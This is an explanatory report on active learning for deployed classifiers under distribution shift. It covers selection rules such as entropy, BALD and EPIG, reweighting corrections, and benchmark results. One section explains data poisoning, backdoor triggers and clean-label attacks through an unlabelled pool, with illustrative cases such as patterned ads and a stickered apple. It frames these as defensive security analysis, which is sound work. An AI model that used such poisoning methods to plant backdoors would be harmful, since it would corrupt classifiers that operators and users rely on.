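# Active learning for adapting deployed models to out-of-distribution data, and the security risks of retraining from an unlabelled pool

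## How a deployed model chooses new data to learn from

Active learning is a training method in which the model selects items from an unlabelled pool for people to label next. The model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as junk mail and wanted mail. Engineers train a classifier on examples that already have the right answer, called the label, by adjusting its numerical parameters until its predictions agree with the labels. The parameters ordinarily stay fixed after deployment.

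*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common uses of active learning. Some engineers use it to build a model from scratch when they can afford few labels. Others use it after deployment, when a working model meets out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data drawn from a different distribution than the training data, and has to adapt without anyone labelling everything that arrives. Adapting a model this way carries an inherent security risk, because the new data often come from outside the operator's control and some of the people who supply them may want the model to learn the wrong thing.

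### Why a fixed model gets worse

Training relies on the assumption that a model's future inputs will resemble its training data. A distribution here means how often different inputs and labels occur, and a distribution shift is any difference between the data a model trained on and the data it now receives.

Models lose much more performance over time on some tasks than on others. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained classifiers to tell male from female students in 37,921 American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013, each time training on portraits up to a cutoff year and testing on later ones. Their best convolutional networks (a standard design for images) scored about 93% on held-out portraits from the training period and about 79% on average over later years. A much cruder network lost only 7 points, but it started at 69%. They suggest that the cues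 that separate the classes most sharply within one period also become outdated fastest, as hairstyles, clothes and picture quality change. On another task, sorting scientific preprints into subjects, most types of model lost only about 3 points from a ranking score near 98.

A model's performance can decay within a year. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a classifier of questions on Stack Exchange, a network of public question-and-answer forums, for 52 weeks. The version trained once declined gradually, while a version retrained every 13 weeks recovered sharply after each retraining. Retraining helped less in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), where a fraud detector's F1 score (a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of frauds caught) fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive test windows. Retrained versions scored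 6 to 10% higher than the fixed one but still declined. Some of that fall may have little to do with the detector, since fraud became rarer at the point of the steepest drop, and F1 tends to fall when the thing being detected becomes rarer. Malware detectors also lose accuracy over time, as new malicious programs appear.

*Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports that even large models such as GPT-4 and Gemini do worse on data from after their training period, and that they cost too much to retrain often.

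### Four ways the data can change

Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for its label. Holzinger and Colletti separate three kinds of shift by which probability moves.

In covariate shift, the inputs $P(X)$ change while the relation of input to label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays fixed. For example, snow changes how number plates look to a car-park camera trained in summer, but the letters on them still mean the same thing. In label shift, the class frequencies $P(Y)$ change. A program that predicts illnesses from symptoms will encounter far more influenza among coughing patients in January than in June. The fraud data above also show this shift, with the fraud rate falling from 3.49% to 3.13% between two windows. In concept drift, strictly defined, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so the same input should now get a different label. For example, a reader who welcomed a shop's newsletter last year now regards the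 same text as junk.

A new class causes a more basic problem, because none of the labels the model can choose from is correct. For example, a self-checkout camera trained on the fruit a shop used to stock has no label for dragon fruit when the shop starts selling it. *Learning After Model Deployment* (Kaymak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to the closed-world assumption, which is that every class the model will encounter was in its training data.

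These changes usually occur together, so the terms for them are used loosely. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) use "concept drift" in advertising both for changes in Google's policies and for the appearance of new types of unsafe advertisement. From here on, this report also uses the term in this wider sense, to mean any change over time in the data or in how inputs relate to labels.

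The distinctions still matter in practice because they affect when labels are needed. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026), software that monitors only the inputs can often detect covariate shift, whereas repairing a changed relation between input and label typically takes labelled data. Nobody can tell from the newsletter's text that its reader has lost interest, so someone has to ask the reader.

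### What labels cost

Labelling data can take a lot of time and expertise. According to figures collected in *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), marking up speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and marking individual speech sounds can take 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for one minute of audio. Finding the people and organisations in a simple news story, and the relations between them, can take half an hour. Biomedical text often needs annotators with doctorates.

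Those numbers are old, and language models now produce first-draft labels for almost nothing, but cheap labels are not necessarily good. Krause and Chang measured agreement on two tasks of recognising unsafe advertisements, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their experts agreed with one another at 0.81 and 0.78, while crowdsourced workers agreed with the experts at only 0.59 and 0.41. An operator with a stream of new data therefore has a labelling budget, the number of items that competent people can label in a round or a month, and it is usually a tiny fraction of what arrives.

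### One turn of the cycle

The operator first collects new items into an unlabelled pool. A rule called the acquisition function scores every item in the pool using the current model's output. The operator sends the best-scoring items, as many as the budget allows, to the oracle, meaning whoever or whatever supplies the labels (usually a human annotator). The operator then adds the newly labelled items to the labelled set, retrains the model, and uses the improved model to score the remaining pool. The loop stops when the money runs out or the accuracy stops rising.

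Google's advertising group runs a version of this on advertisers' content, as Krause and Chang describe. A language model given only a written instruction ("Is this ad clickbait?") first sorts a very large set of advertisements into clickbait and benign. Software groups similar advertisements within each set and finds overlaps between clickbait and benign groups, which suggest that the model confuses them. From each overlap it takes pairs of near neighbours with opposite labels for experts to judge. The team splits the judgements at random into one set for measuring the model and one for fine-tuning it (training it further from its current parameters), and then the process repeats.

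After five or six rounds, the experts had labelled a few hundred items. A model of 3.25 billion parameters trained on these items reached a kappa of 0.56 with the experts on the easier task and 0.38 on the harder one, compared with 0.36 and 0.23 for the same model trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. A smaller model, of 1.8 billion parameters, gained essentially nothing. The larger model's improvement is impressive, but it can't be credited to the choice of items alone, because the curated items were also better labelled. Krause and Chang report no model trained on randomly chosen items with expert labels, which would isolate the effect of selection. Their test items also came from the selection process, so they over-represent hard borderline cases.

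In pool-based selection, the rule ranks a whole collection and selects the highest-ranked items for labelling. In stream-based selection, items arrive one at a time and the system immediately decides whether to request a label, typically by comparing the item's score with a threshold. Settles found the pool-based form much more common in applications, but thought the stream-based form could be useful on devices with little memory or processing power. The difference has some bearing on security, because an item in a stream usually only has to pass the threshold to get a label, rather than outrank other items in a pool.

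Early algorithms requested one label at a time. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that this does not work with neural networks because a single extra example has no measurable effect and each request would need a full round of training. Practical systems therefore label in batches. *FACT* (2026) deals with an extreme form, "active finetuning", in which the operator of a model already trained on a large general dataset uses the whole labelling budget in a single round.

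### Scoring by uncertainty

The most widely used acquisition functions pick the items on which the model's prediction is least certain, which is called uncertainty sampling. A classifier with $K$ classes gives each item probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that add up to 1, and three formulas turn these probabilities into a score.

Entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over all the classes, and the rule takes the items with the largest value:

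$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Margin sampling selects the inputs with the smallest gap between the model's two highest probabilities, $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$. Least-confidence sampling selects the inputs with the largest $1 - p_{(1)}$, which is the probability that the model's best guess is wrong if its probabilities are well calibrated.

Suppose the pool holds three items and there is money for one label. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

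| Predicted probabilities | Entropy | Margin | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | **1.08** | 0.05 | **0.60** |
| (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) | 0.78 | **0.02** | 0.50 |
| (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.10 |

Entropy and least confidence both choose the item with probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), whose entropy is close to the three-class maximum of about 1.10. Margin chooses (0.50, 0.48, 0.02), where the model gives one class almost no probability and is split almost evenly between the other two, so a label would settle which of those two is correct. With only two classes, the three rules always agree, because each picks the item whose probabilities are closest to one half.

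None of the rules would select an example with predicted probabilities of (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) for paid labelling. That is sensible if the model's prediction is correct. But the scores are calculated from the model's own probabilities, so a confident mistake gets the same score as an equally confident correct prediction.

Choosing examples by uncertainty works well when the pool and the test items come from the same source. In a toy problem from Settles, with 400 points in two overlapping clouds, a simple classifier was right 70% of the time after training on 30 randomly chosen labels and 90% of the time after training on 30 chosen by uncertainty. On real messages from baseball and hockey newsgroups, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random choice and 81% with uncertainty. The pool and the test items shared a source in both cases, but a deployed model may have to handle data from a different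 source than its pool.

### Scoring by diversity, and by both

Uncertainty has a known failure in batches. If the model is unsure about one blurred photograph it is probably unsure about fifty similar ones, and a rule that takes the top fifty scores will pay for nearly the same label fifty times. Diversity-based selection avoids this by spreading the choices out. Sener and Savarese's core-set method ignores uncertainty altogether. It represents each item as a point, using the network's internal features, and looks for the set of labelled points $s$ that makes the worst-covered item as close as possible to a labelled neighbour:

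$$\min_{s} \; \max_{i} \; \min_{j \in s} \Delta(x_i, x_j)$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between two points. The justification is a bound they prove, under assumptions that include zero error on the labelled items: the gap between a model's average loss on the labelled subset and on the whole collection grows with this covering distance, so a label that does not shrink the distance does nothing for the bound. The weak point is the features. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, found that on complicated data core-set often did worse than random choice when the network was not a convolutional one, because distances between its internal features then meant little.

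Their own method, BADGE, is a hybrid of uncertainty and diversity. For each item it computes the gradient, the direction and size of the change that training would make to the network's last layer if the model's current best guess were the true label. The squared length of that gradient is

$$\Big(\sum_{k} p_k^2 + 1 - 2p_{(1)}\Big)\,\lVert z \rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the vector of features that enters the last layer. For the three items in the table the bracket comes to 0.545, 0.481 and 0.015, so if their features have equal length BADGE regards the two doubtful items as almost equally worth having and practically ignores the confident one. It then draws a batch item by item, favouring gradients that lie far from those already drawn. Long gradients mean uncertainty and distant ones mean variety, and the method needs no hand-set weight to balance the two.

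### Training again

Once the new labels arrive, the operator can retrain from random parameters on all the old and new data, or continue training from the model's current parameters. Continuing can take less computation, but *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) showed that networks trained this way did worse on test data than networks trained from scratch, even though they fitted their training data just as well.

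Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, reproduced the problem with an image classifier trained on 70 classes. When they added 30 more, simply continuing training was slower and less accurate than starting over. Shrinking the old parameters and mixing in a little randomness restored the network's ability to learn. With some further changes to the training procedure, continued training matched a fresh start with up to 2.7 times less computation. However, they kept all the old data. An operator who trains only on the new labels risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new examples overwrite earlier skills. *Continual Deep Active Learning for Medical Imaging* (2025) rejects both retraining from scratch in every round, because it is wasteful, and plain fine-tuning, because it causes too much forgetting. A common compromise is replay, which mixes stored old examples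 into each round, and *TypiCore* (2026) builds active learning into it.

Forgetting also affects which items are worth labelling. *Active Learning for Continual Learning* (2025) tested acquisition functions on a network that learned a series of tasks. Most of the functions based only on the new task did worse than random selection, because the network forgot too much of what it had learned before.

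In published experiments, Ash and colleagues retrain the model from scratch each round, while Zhi and colleagues continue from the previous round's parameters. Afdideh and colleagues list several possible triggers for retraining, including a fixed schedule, a measured fall in performance, an alarm from drift-detection software, a change in the systems that feed the model, and a person's decision to retrain.

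### Who can write to the pool

The cycle described so far does not include a check on where each item came from. That is the first thing to know for security, and pools fall roughly into three types.

Some unlabelled pools come from the deployer's own sensors. Hospital scanners are the standard example, and some systems select from a continuous stream of images as a hospital's scanners change. An outsider would have to get into the hospital's network to add an image. But owning the sensor does not fully protect the pool, since anyone can put up a sign for an operator's car camera to photograph.

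Other pools consist of what customers upload. Google's advertisers write the advertisements that its classifier classifies, and some of them would profit from different results. However, they have accounts, which an operator can trace and close. In some services the users also supply the labels, so a hostile user can control both an example and its label. Settles mentions the "spam" button in e-mail and star ratings for films as labels that cost the operator nothing.

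The pool can also come from open platforms, such as Stack Exchange, or the web at large, where almost anyone can post under almost any name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) says attackers can manipulate the internet data used to train large models.

### The vocabulary of attacks

Poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what the model learns. The idea is older than deep learning, and NIST dates the first poisoning attacks on spam filters to 2008. Some attacks aim only to make the model worse. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The attacker therefore has to place the trigger both in the training data and in the input they later want the model to get wrong.

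A clean-label attack can get past human annotators because every poisoned item carries its correct label. For example, an advertiser could upload harmless advertisements with a faint pattern in the background, which annotators would correctly label as harmless. If the model learns to associate the pattern with that label, it may later pass a prohibited advertisement that contains the same pattern. NIST's definition emphasises that the attacker does not control the labels, which is nearly equivalent when trusted annotators label the data in the active learning cycle.

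Active learning adds an obstacle that ordinary poisoning does not face, because items that the acquisition function does not select are never labelled or used for training. Researchers therefore report both the poison selection rate, which is the share of the attacker's items selected for labelling, and the attack success rate, which is the share of the attacker's test inputs that the model misclassifies as the attacker wants. If the operator labelled a random tenth of the pool, an attacker could expect about a tenth of the poisoned items to be selected. An acquisition function is more predictable than random selection, and laboratory attacks exploit this by making poisoned items that it scores highly.

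How well an attacker can predict the scores depends on what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its parameters, a grey-box attacker sees only its confidence scores, and a black-box attacker sees only its predicted labels. (NIST instead uses "gray-box" for any partial knowledge, including knowing the model's design but not its parameters.) A grey-box attacker can compute entropy, margin and least confidence exactly. Core-set and BADGE also use the network's internal features, which only a white-box attacker can obtain directly. A black-box attacker has to guess all of these scores.

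Zhi and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameters and can alter some of the new items before they reach the pool, but cannot change the original training data or influence the annotators. They argue that tampering with the original data usually takes an insider, while an outsider can alter newly arriving data. That is plausible for customers' uploads and data from the web. Knowledge of a company's deployed model's parameters is a much stronger assumption, and NIST studies such attackers mainly to test systems against the worst case. An attack shown only under that assumption is weak evidence about what an outsider who can only upload data could do.

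## Theory: what selection rules pick when the pool differs from the data that matter

An acquisition function is designed to select a skewed sample of the pool for labelling. Uncertainty sampling selects borderline cases, and core-set methods select cases that lie far apart. If the pool also differs from the inputs that the retrained model will classify, both the selection rule and the pool make the training set unrepresentative of those inputs. Statistical corrections exist for both problems, but each correction has drawbacks.

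### Correcting for the wrong pool

Training lowers the model's average loss, where the loss on an example is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Write $L(x)$ for the expected loss at an input $x$, $p_{\text{pool}}(x)$ for how often $x$ occurs in the pool, and $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ for how often it will occur in use. The operator wants a low average over future inputs but can only compute averages over labelled items from the pool. Multiplying and dividing by $p_{\text{pool}}(x)$ connects the two:

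$$\int p_{\text{test}}(x)\,L(x)\,dx = \int p_{\text{pool}}(x)\,w(x)\,L(x)\,dx, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}$$

The factor $w(x)$ is the importance weight. If a kind of input makes up 2% of the pool and 10% of future traffic, each labelled example of it should count five times. If it makes up 30% of the pool and 3% of the traffic, each one should count as a tenth of an example.

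The derivation assumes that $L(x)$ is the same in both distributions, so the weights correct for covariate shift but not for a change in which label is right. It also assumes that the pool contains every kind of input the model will meet, because weighting can't make up for missing examples. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting as the principled and widely adopted correction for distribution shift. In practice, the ratio is unknown, so the operator has to estimate it from finite samples, and errors in the estimate carry over into the trained model.

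### Correcting for the selection

The second correction deals with the acquisition function's own preferences. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked it out for the pool-based case. Suppose the pool holds $N$ items, the budget covers $M$ labels, and $q_m$ is the probability with which the rule picked the item it took at step $m$. Simply dividing each loss by its selection probability gives the wrong answer, because an item that already has a label can't come up again. Their first estimator, PURE, allows for this but gives earlier picks more weight than later ones, even under random selection. Their second, LURE, removes that imbalance by giving the $m$-th pick the weight

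$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

Under random selection, every weight is 1. Otherwise, items the rule was less likely to pick get larger weights. For a fixed model, the weighted average is unbiased, meaning it averages out to the true loss over many repetitions.

The proof requires every unlabelled item to have some chance of selection. Acquisition functions usually break this condition because they always take the top-scoring item, which leaves the others with no chance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either drawing items at random with probabilities that rise with the score, or taking the top-scoring item most of the time and otherwise picking at random regardless of score.

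In one example of the second option, the pool has 1,000 items, the budget is 50 labels, and the rule takes the top-scoring item nine times in ten and a random item otherwise. For the first label, the top-scoring item gets a weight of 0.05 and any other item gets 9.6. After all 50 labels, about five random picks carry more than 95% of the total weight, and the 45 top-scoring picks share the rest. The estimate is unbiased but roughly as noisy as one based on five labels.

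The noise falls when the selection probabilities track the losses. If each item's probability were exactly proportional to its loss, the LURE estimate would equal the whole pool's average loss after any number of labels. This can't be arranged in practice, because the losses depend on labels that nobody has seen. The evidence on how close real rules come is mixed. Farquhar and colleagues tried a randomised form of BALD, an acquisition function described below, on handwritten digits, and the corrected estimates varied no more than the uncorrected ones. But *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) reports high variance for LURE with scores of the same kind.

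Training on a better estimate of the loss doesn't always produce a better model, either. In linear regression, the weights brought the fitted line close to the one that the whole labelled pool would have given. In a neural network with about 80,000 parameters, they made test loss and accuracy slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues' explanation is that hard examples make the average loss on the selected data too high, while overfitting (learning the peculiarities of the training examples) makes it too low. In the network these two errors partly cancelled, so removing the first left the second without an offset.

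They also expect LURE to matter less when the training data misrepresent the test data, because the error from the shift will tend to be much larger than the error from selection. LURE treats the pool as the population of interest, so an operator who adapts a model to a shift still needs the ratio $p_{\text{test}}/p_{\text{pool}}$, which is harder to obtain than LURE's weights. *Regularized Transport Weights* (Guo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) treats selection and weighting as a single problem. It chooses which target items to label and reweights them together with the old labelled data, trading coverage of the target against noise in the labels, and proves a bound on how well the result generalises.

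### BALD, or information about the model

Weights can only adjust the influence of labels that the operator has already bought. A different line of theory changes which labels to buy. Its standard acquisition function is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, which Houlsby and colleagues introduced in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). It treats the model's parameters $\theta$ as uncertain and scores an item by the mutual information between its label $y$ and those parameters, which is the amount that the label should reduce uncertainty about them:

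$$\text{BALD}(x) = I(y;\theta \mid x) = H\big[p(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[H\big[p(y \mid x,\theta)\big]\Big]$$

In practice an engineer keeps many versions of the model that all fit the labelled data. The score is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. It is high when each version makes a confident prediction but the predictions differ. If a photograph is so blurred that every version assigns equal probability to each class, the two entropies are equal and the score is zero.

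Plain entropy would rank that photograph at the top, which can waste a lot of money on labels. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) measured the waste on a set of small images for which it could calculate exactly how much of the model's uncertainty more data would remove. Selecting by that quantity took 47.8% fewer labels than selecting by entropy to reach the same moderate performance. BALD only approximates that quantity, using whatever versions of the model the engineer has.

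BALD's formula doesn't account for which inputs the model will be used on. This is a problem because versions of a model tend to disagree most about inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the score rises as inputs become more unusual. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal, 2021) plots the score for a simple curve-fitting model with one input, and the score is highest infinitely far from the data.

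*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) proves that measurements with an arbitrarily high BALD score can give almost no information about the predictions that matter. In its example, an unknown function is modelled so that its values at $x$ and $x'$ have correlation $\exp(-(x-x')^2)$, which makes points more than a few units apart practically unrelated. The operator only needs predictions between 0 and 1 but measures the function at $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. As $M$ grows, the BALD score of the measurements goes to infinity and the information about the predictions goes to zero. With $M = 10$, each of the ten measurements yields about 0.35 nats (the unit of information under natural logarithms), or 3.5 in all, but even the closest measurement, at 10, has a correlation below $10^{-35}$ with the function's value anywhere between 0 and 1.

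This failure doesn't require any distribution shift. A larger pool from the same source contains more outliers, and Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD's accuracy on a two-dimensional toy task fell as the pool grew. With 100,000 items, BALD did far worse than random selection. They argue that the operator often can't tell at the start which items are irrelevant, and so can't discard them beforehand. An item that would be rare in use may still share features with common ones, so its label may be informative.

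### EPIG, or information about the predictions

Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) puts the missing distribution into the formula. The operator supplies a sample of target inputs $x_*$, unlabelled examples of what the model will have to classify. The score is the average information that a candidate's label $y$ gives about a target's label $y_*$:

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_* \sim p_*}\big[\,I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*)\,\big]$$

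where $p_*$ is the distribution of target inputs. The idea goes back to David MacKay, who proposed it in 1992 as the mean marginal information gain.

Suppose a mail filter has to learn two facts: whether notices from a new delivery firm are wanted, and whether messages in an obscure file format are wanted. It currently gives even odds on both. Of the target messages, 95% are delivery notices and 5% are in the obscure format. There is money for one label, and the pool holds three messages:

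- a garbled delivery notice, which the annotator will label correctly only 80% of the time
- a clear message in the obscure format, whose label would settle the second question
- a message so ambiguous that its label will be a coin toss whatever the facts are

| Message | Entropy | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled delivery notice | 0.69 | 0.19 | **0.18** |
| Obscure format | 0.69 | **0.69** | 0.03 |
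| Ambiguous message | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Entropy is the same for all three messages, because the filter gives even odds on each. BALD subtracts the part of the entropy that would remain if both facts were known. That part is 0.50 for the garbled notice, zero for the obscure format and the full 0.69 for the ambiguous message, which leaves gains of 0.19, 0.69 and zero. BALD therefore selects the obscure format, whatever the target messages are. EPIG multiplies each gain by the share of target messages that it helps with. This gives $0.95 \times 0.19 = 0.18$ for the garbled notice and $0.05 \times 0.69 = 0.03$ for the obscure format, so EPIG selects the garbled notice. If more than about 22% of target messages were in the obscure format, EPIG would select the obscure format instead.

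Kirsch and colleagues tested selection by target on a pool that mixed images of clothing with handwritten digits. They evaluated the model on one of the two, treated the other as junk, and then swapped the roles. In some runs they refused to label the junk, and in others they trained the model to assign it equal probability across all classes. They compared BALD with JEPIG, a variant of EPIG that scores information about a whole set of target inputs jointly. JEPIG beat BALD in every combination of these settings and picked less junk in all but one. With small colour photographs and house numbers, it beat BALD in all but one combination. The experiments were small, with five runs each, and because they used JEPIG, they support selection by target in general more than EPIG in particular.

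In Bickford Smith and colleagues' hardest test of EPIG, the model had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, while the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers and the annotator marked the other eight as "neither". EPIG beat random choice, BALD, entropy and BADGE. It kept most of its advantage even when they drew the target inputs from the pool itself, including the other eight digits.

Frey (2026), in *When, Where, How*, adapted EPIG to tabular models that never retrain and learn only from the labelled rows supplied with each question. Across 20 datasets, a rule that mainly spread the labels out was best for roughly the first 40 labels. The EPIG version overtook it at about 60 and finished with a kappa of 0.578 against the true labels, compared with 0.549 for the other rule. The early lag makes sense, because EPIG relies on the model's predictions for the targets, which are poor when the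 model has very few labels. A cruder rule, which finds the targets with the least certain predictions and labels the nearest pool item to each, did about as well as EPIG with an eighth of the computation. Frey split each dataset at random into pool and test items, so the result shows that knowing the targets helps even without a shift, but doesn't measure how much it helps under one.

Knowing the targets does not always help. Kirsch and colleagues expect EPIG and BALD to perform alike when the model mainly needs to learn general features, such as the edges and textures in photographs, because it can learn those even from irrelevant images. They expect the same when researchers have already designed the network around the task. The pool may also contain little information about the targets. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) defines a measure of how much a learner can find out about a target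 set from the items it can sample, and that amount limits what any acquisition function can achieve.

With EPIG, the sample of targets also needs protecting. If it comes from a trusted record of real use, an outsider can influence only the candidates. If the operator draws it from an open pool, as in the most convenient of Bickford Smith and colleagues' experiments, anyone who adds many inputs to the pool also changes which inputs count as relevant.

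### When only the class frequencies change

Importance weights are much easier to estimate under label shift, provided that each class still looks the same as before. The weights then depend only on the label:

$$r(y) = \frac{P_{\text{test}}(y)}{P_{\text{source}}(y)}, \qquad \text{assuming } P_{\text{test}}(x \mid y) = P_{\text{source}}(x \mid y)$$

An operator can estimate these weights without new labels. Suppose half of a clinic's labelled patients from January have influenza, and its model detects 90% of the influenza cases and wrongly flags 20% of the other patients. In June the model predicts influenza for 34% of patients. If the true share is $s$, then $0.9s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.34$, which gives $s = 0.2$. Influenza cases should then get a weight of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, and the others a weight of $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. With more classes, the same calculation involves inverting the model's confusion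 matrix.

Large weights bring back the variance problem. The alternative is class-balanced sampling, in which the operator picks items so that each class gets its share of the labelling budget. But the true classes of unlabelled items are unknown, so the operator has to use the model's predictions, and its mistakes introduce bias. *Active Learning under Label Shift* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) combines weighting and class-balanced sampling in a method called MALLS. The method uses sampling to get from the pool to an intermediate mix of classes, called the medial distribution, and weights to get from that mix to the target.

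Their error bound has one term for the distance that weighting has to cover, one for the distance that sampling has to cover, and one that depends on neither. The first term grows with its distance and shrinks as labels accumulate. The second grows with its distance multiplied by the error rate of the initial model, whose predictions guide the sampling. More labels don't shrink the second term, so the worse the initial model is, the more of the total distance weighting should cover.

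For the medial distribution they recommend equal shares for every class, because sampling towards balance takes far fewer examples than sampling away from it. If 99 of 100 examples belong to one class, balancing them takes 98 more examples of the rare class. Going from 50 of each to a ratio of 99 to 1 would take 4,900 more examples of one class. It is therefore best to sample towards balance and use weights to get from there to an uneven distribution.

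Zhao and colleagues prove that the trained model's error on the target approaches that of the best model available, plus a term for mistakes in the predicted classes. This term disappears when only weights are used. They also bound the number of labels needed. Under this bound, a bad initial model combined with heavy weighting can cancel out all the labels that active learning saves. In experiments on photographs, including a collection of North American birds, MALLS reduced the number of labels needed by up to 60%. Changing the acquisition function alone does not fix label shift. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) found that label shift hurt all the tested acquisition functions by similar amounts, and recommends correcting for the class frequencies instead.

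All of this assumes that each class keeps its appearance. Zhao and colleagues give the example of snowy owls, which are more common in some cities than in others but look the same everywhere. The assumption may hold in nature, but someone who disguises prohibited advertisements as harmless ones is deliberately changing what the prohibited class looks like. Quotas by predicted class may also help them. The practical version of MALLS takes the most uncertain items within each predicted class, so an uncertain item that the model assigns to a rare class is one of only a few candidates for that class's quota.

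### Useful, useless and hostile novelty

Suppose the self-checkout camera described earlier sends three photographs to the pool. The first shows the new dragon fruit, which the operator most needs to label. The second shows a glove left on the scale, and labelling it would waste money. The third is an attack. It shows an apple on which a customer has put a small sticker, hoping the model will learn to associate the sticker with cheap apples. The model gives all three photographs the same probabilities, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so they have the same entropy, margin and least-confidence scores.

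No refinement of the formula can fix this, because an acquisition function is calculated from the item's content, the model and at most the other items and the targets. It does not use information about who sent the item or why, so two identical files get identical scores whoever uploaded them. A score can be evidence of an item's origin only through the item's content, which an attacker chooses. An operator might notice that most high-scoring items during one attack were hostile, but that share would depend on how many honest customers sent unusual items that week and how careful the attacker was.

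Uncertainty is also a poor test of whether an item is out of distribution (OOD). Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors based on uncertainty don't separate it from being OOD, since a model can also be unsure about an ordinary input. They argue that larger models and better uncertainty estimates don't fix this. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best score for detecting OOD inputs is the ratio of the density of OOD inputs to that of training inputs, $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which doesn't depend on labels. In their analysis, the best score for choosing a single item to label is the expected fall in the retrained model's error over all test inputs.

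They also tested regret, which is how much worse the current model does on an item than the best possible model would. They could calculate it because many people had labelled each image. On a group of image collections, selecting the items with the highest true regret was about as good as random choice or worse, and entropy generally did better. On photographs of faces, where the task was to guess ages, true regret beat random choice by 3 to 8%. *Beyond the Loss Curve* had found a large gain from a similar ideal score, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the data. Even perfect knowledge of where a model is wrong is not a reliable guide to what it should learn next, and it is even less reliable for identifying who is trying to influence its training.

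EPIG is less likely to pick the glove, because the glove's label would reveal little about fruit. It doesn't protect against the apple in the same way, because it favours items whose labels would change the model's predictions on the targets, and the attacker wants to change those predictions. LURE's weights would partly offset an attack that relied on high scores. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, a planted item at the top of the first ranking would have a weight of only 0.05, but a planted item picked at random would have a weight of almost ten.

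The density ratio might flag the sticker as unfamiliar, but it would also flag the dragon fruit, so rejecting everything it flags would stop the model from learning the new stock. The operator needs evidence from outside the photograph to treat the two differently, such as which customer was at the till and what else that customer has scanned.

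## Benchmark experiments on selection under shift, with no attacker

To test a selection rule under shift, researchers usually take a labelled dataset, hide the labels, and reveal the label of each item the rule selects. They then compare the resulting model with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen items. The experiments differ in where the shift lies. In some, the pool contains items that are useless even when labelled. In others, the pool has a different mix of classes from the test data, or the inputs change while the model is in use. Active selection beats random choice by a wide margin in some of these experiments and does worse in others.

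### Items that waste a label

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods, including entropy, least confidence, BALD and core-set, on visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. They used five models and four datasets, with pools of 4,000 to 900,000 questions. Each model started with labels for 5 to 50% of the pool and received more in batches of a tenth of the pool. The methods did about as well as random choice or worse, except that least confidence had a slight edge for one model on a small set of sports questions.

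The pools contained many questions that the models could not learn to answer. Some required outside knowledge ("What does the symbol on the blanket mean?"), some required reading text in the picture, and some, such as "What is on the shelf?", had several correct answers. Karamcheti and colleagues call these collective outliers, because they form a group that differs from the rest of the data even if no single question looks odd. The models stayed uncertain about them, so the selection rules kept choosing them for labelling. Active selection improved as the researchers removed such questions from the pool. However, they identified the questions by tracking how models behaved during training on labelled data, which an operator with an unlabelled pool can't do.

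This failure occurred with no shift between pool and test data. A shift can also waste labels on irrelevant items, which belong to none of the model's classes. In *Pareto Optimization for Active Learning Under Out-of-Distribution Data Scenarios*, Zhan, Dai and colleagues (2023) point out that high entropy is a standard reason to label an item, but also a common sign that it is out of distribution. On one small dataset, almost all the irrelevant items had high entropy, so entropy sampling would have picked most of them first. Rules that select for diversity can also favour irrelevant items, because these often lie far from everything else.

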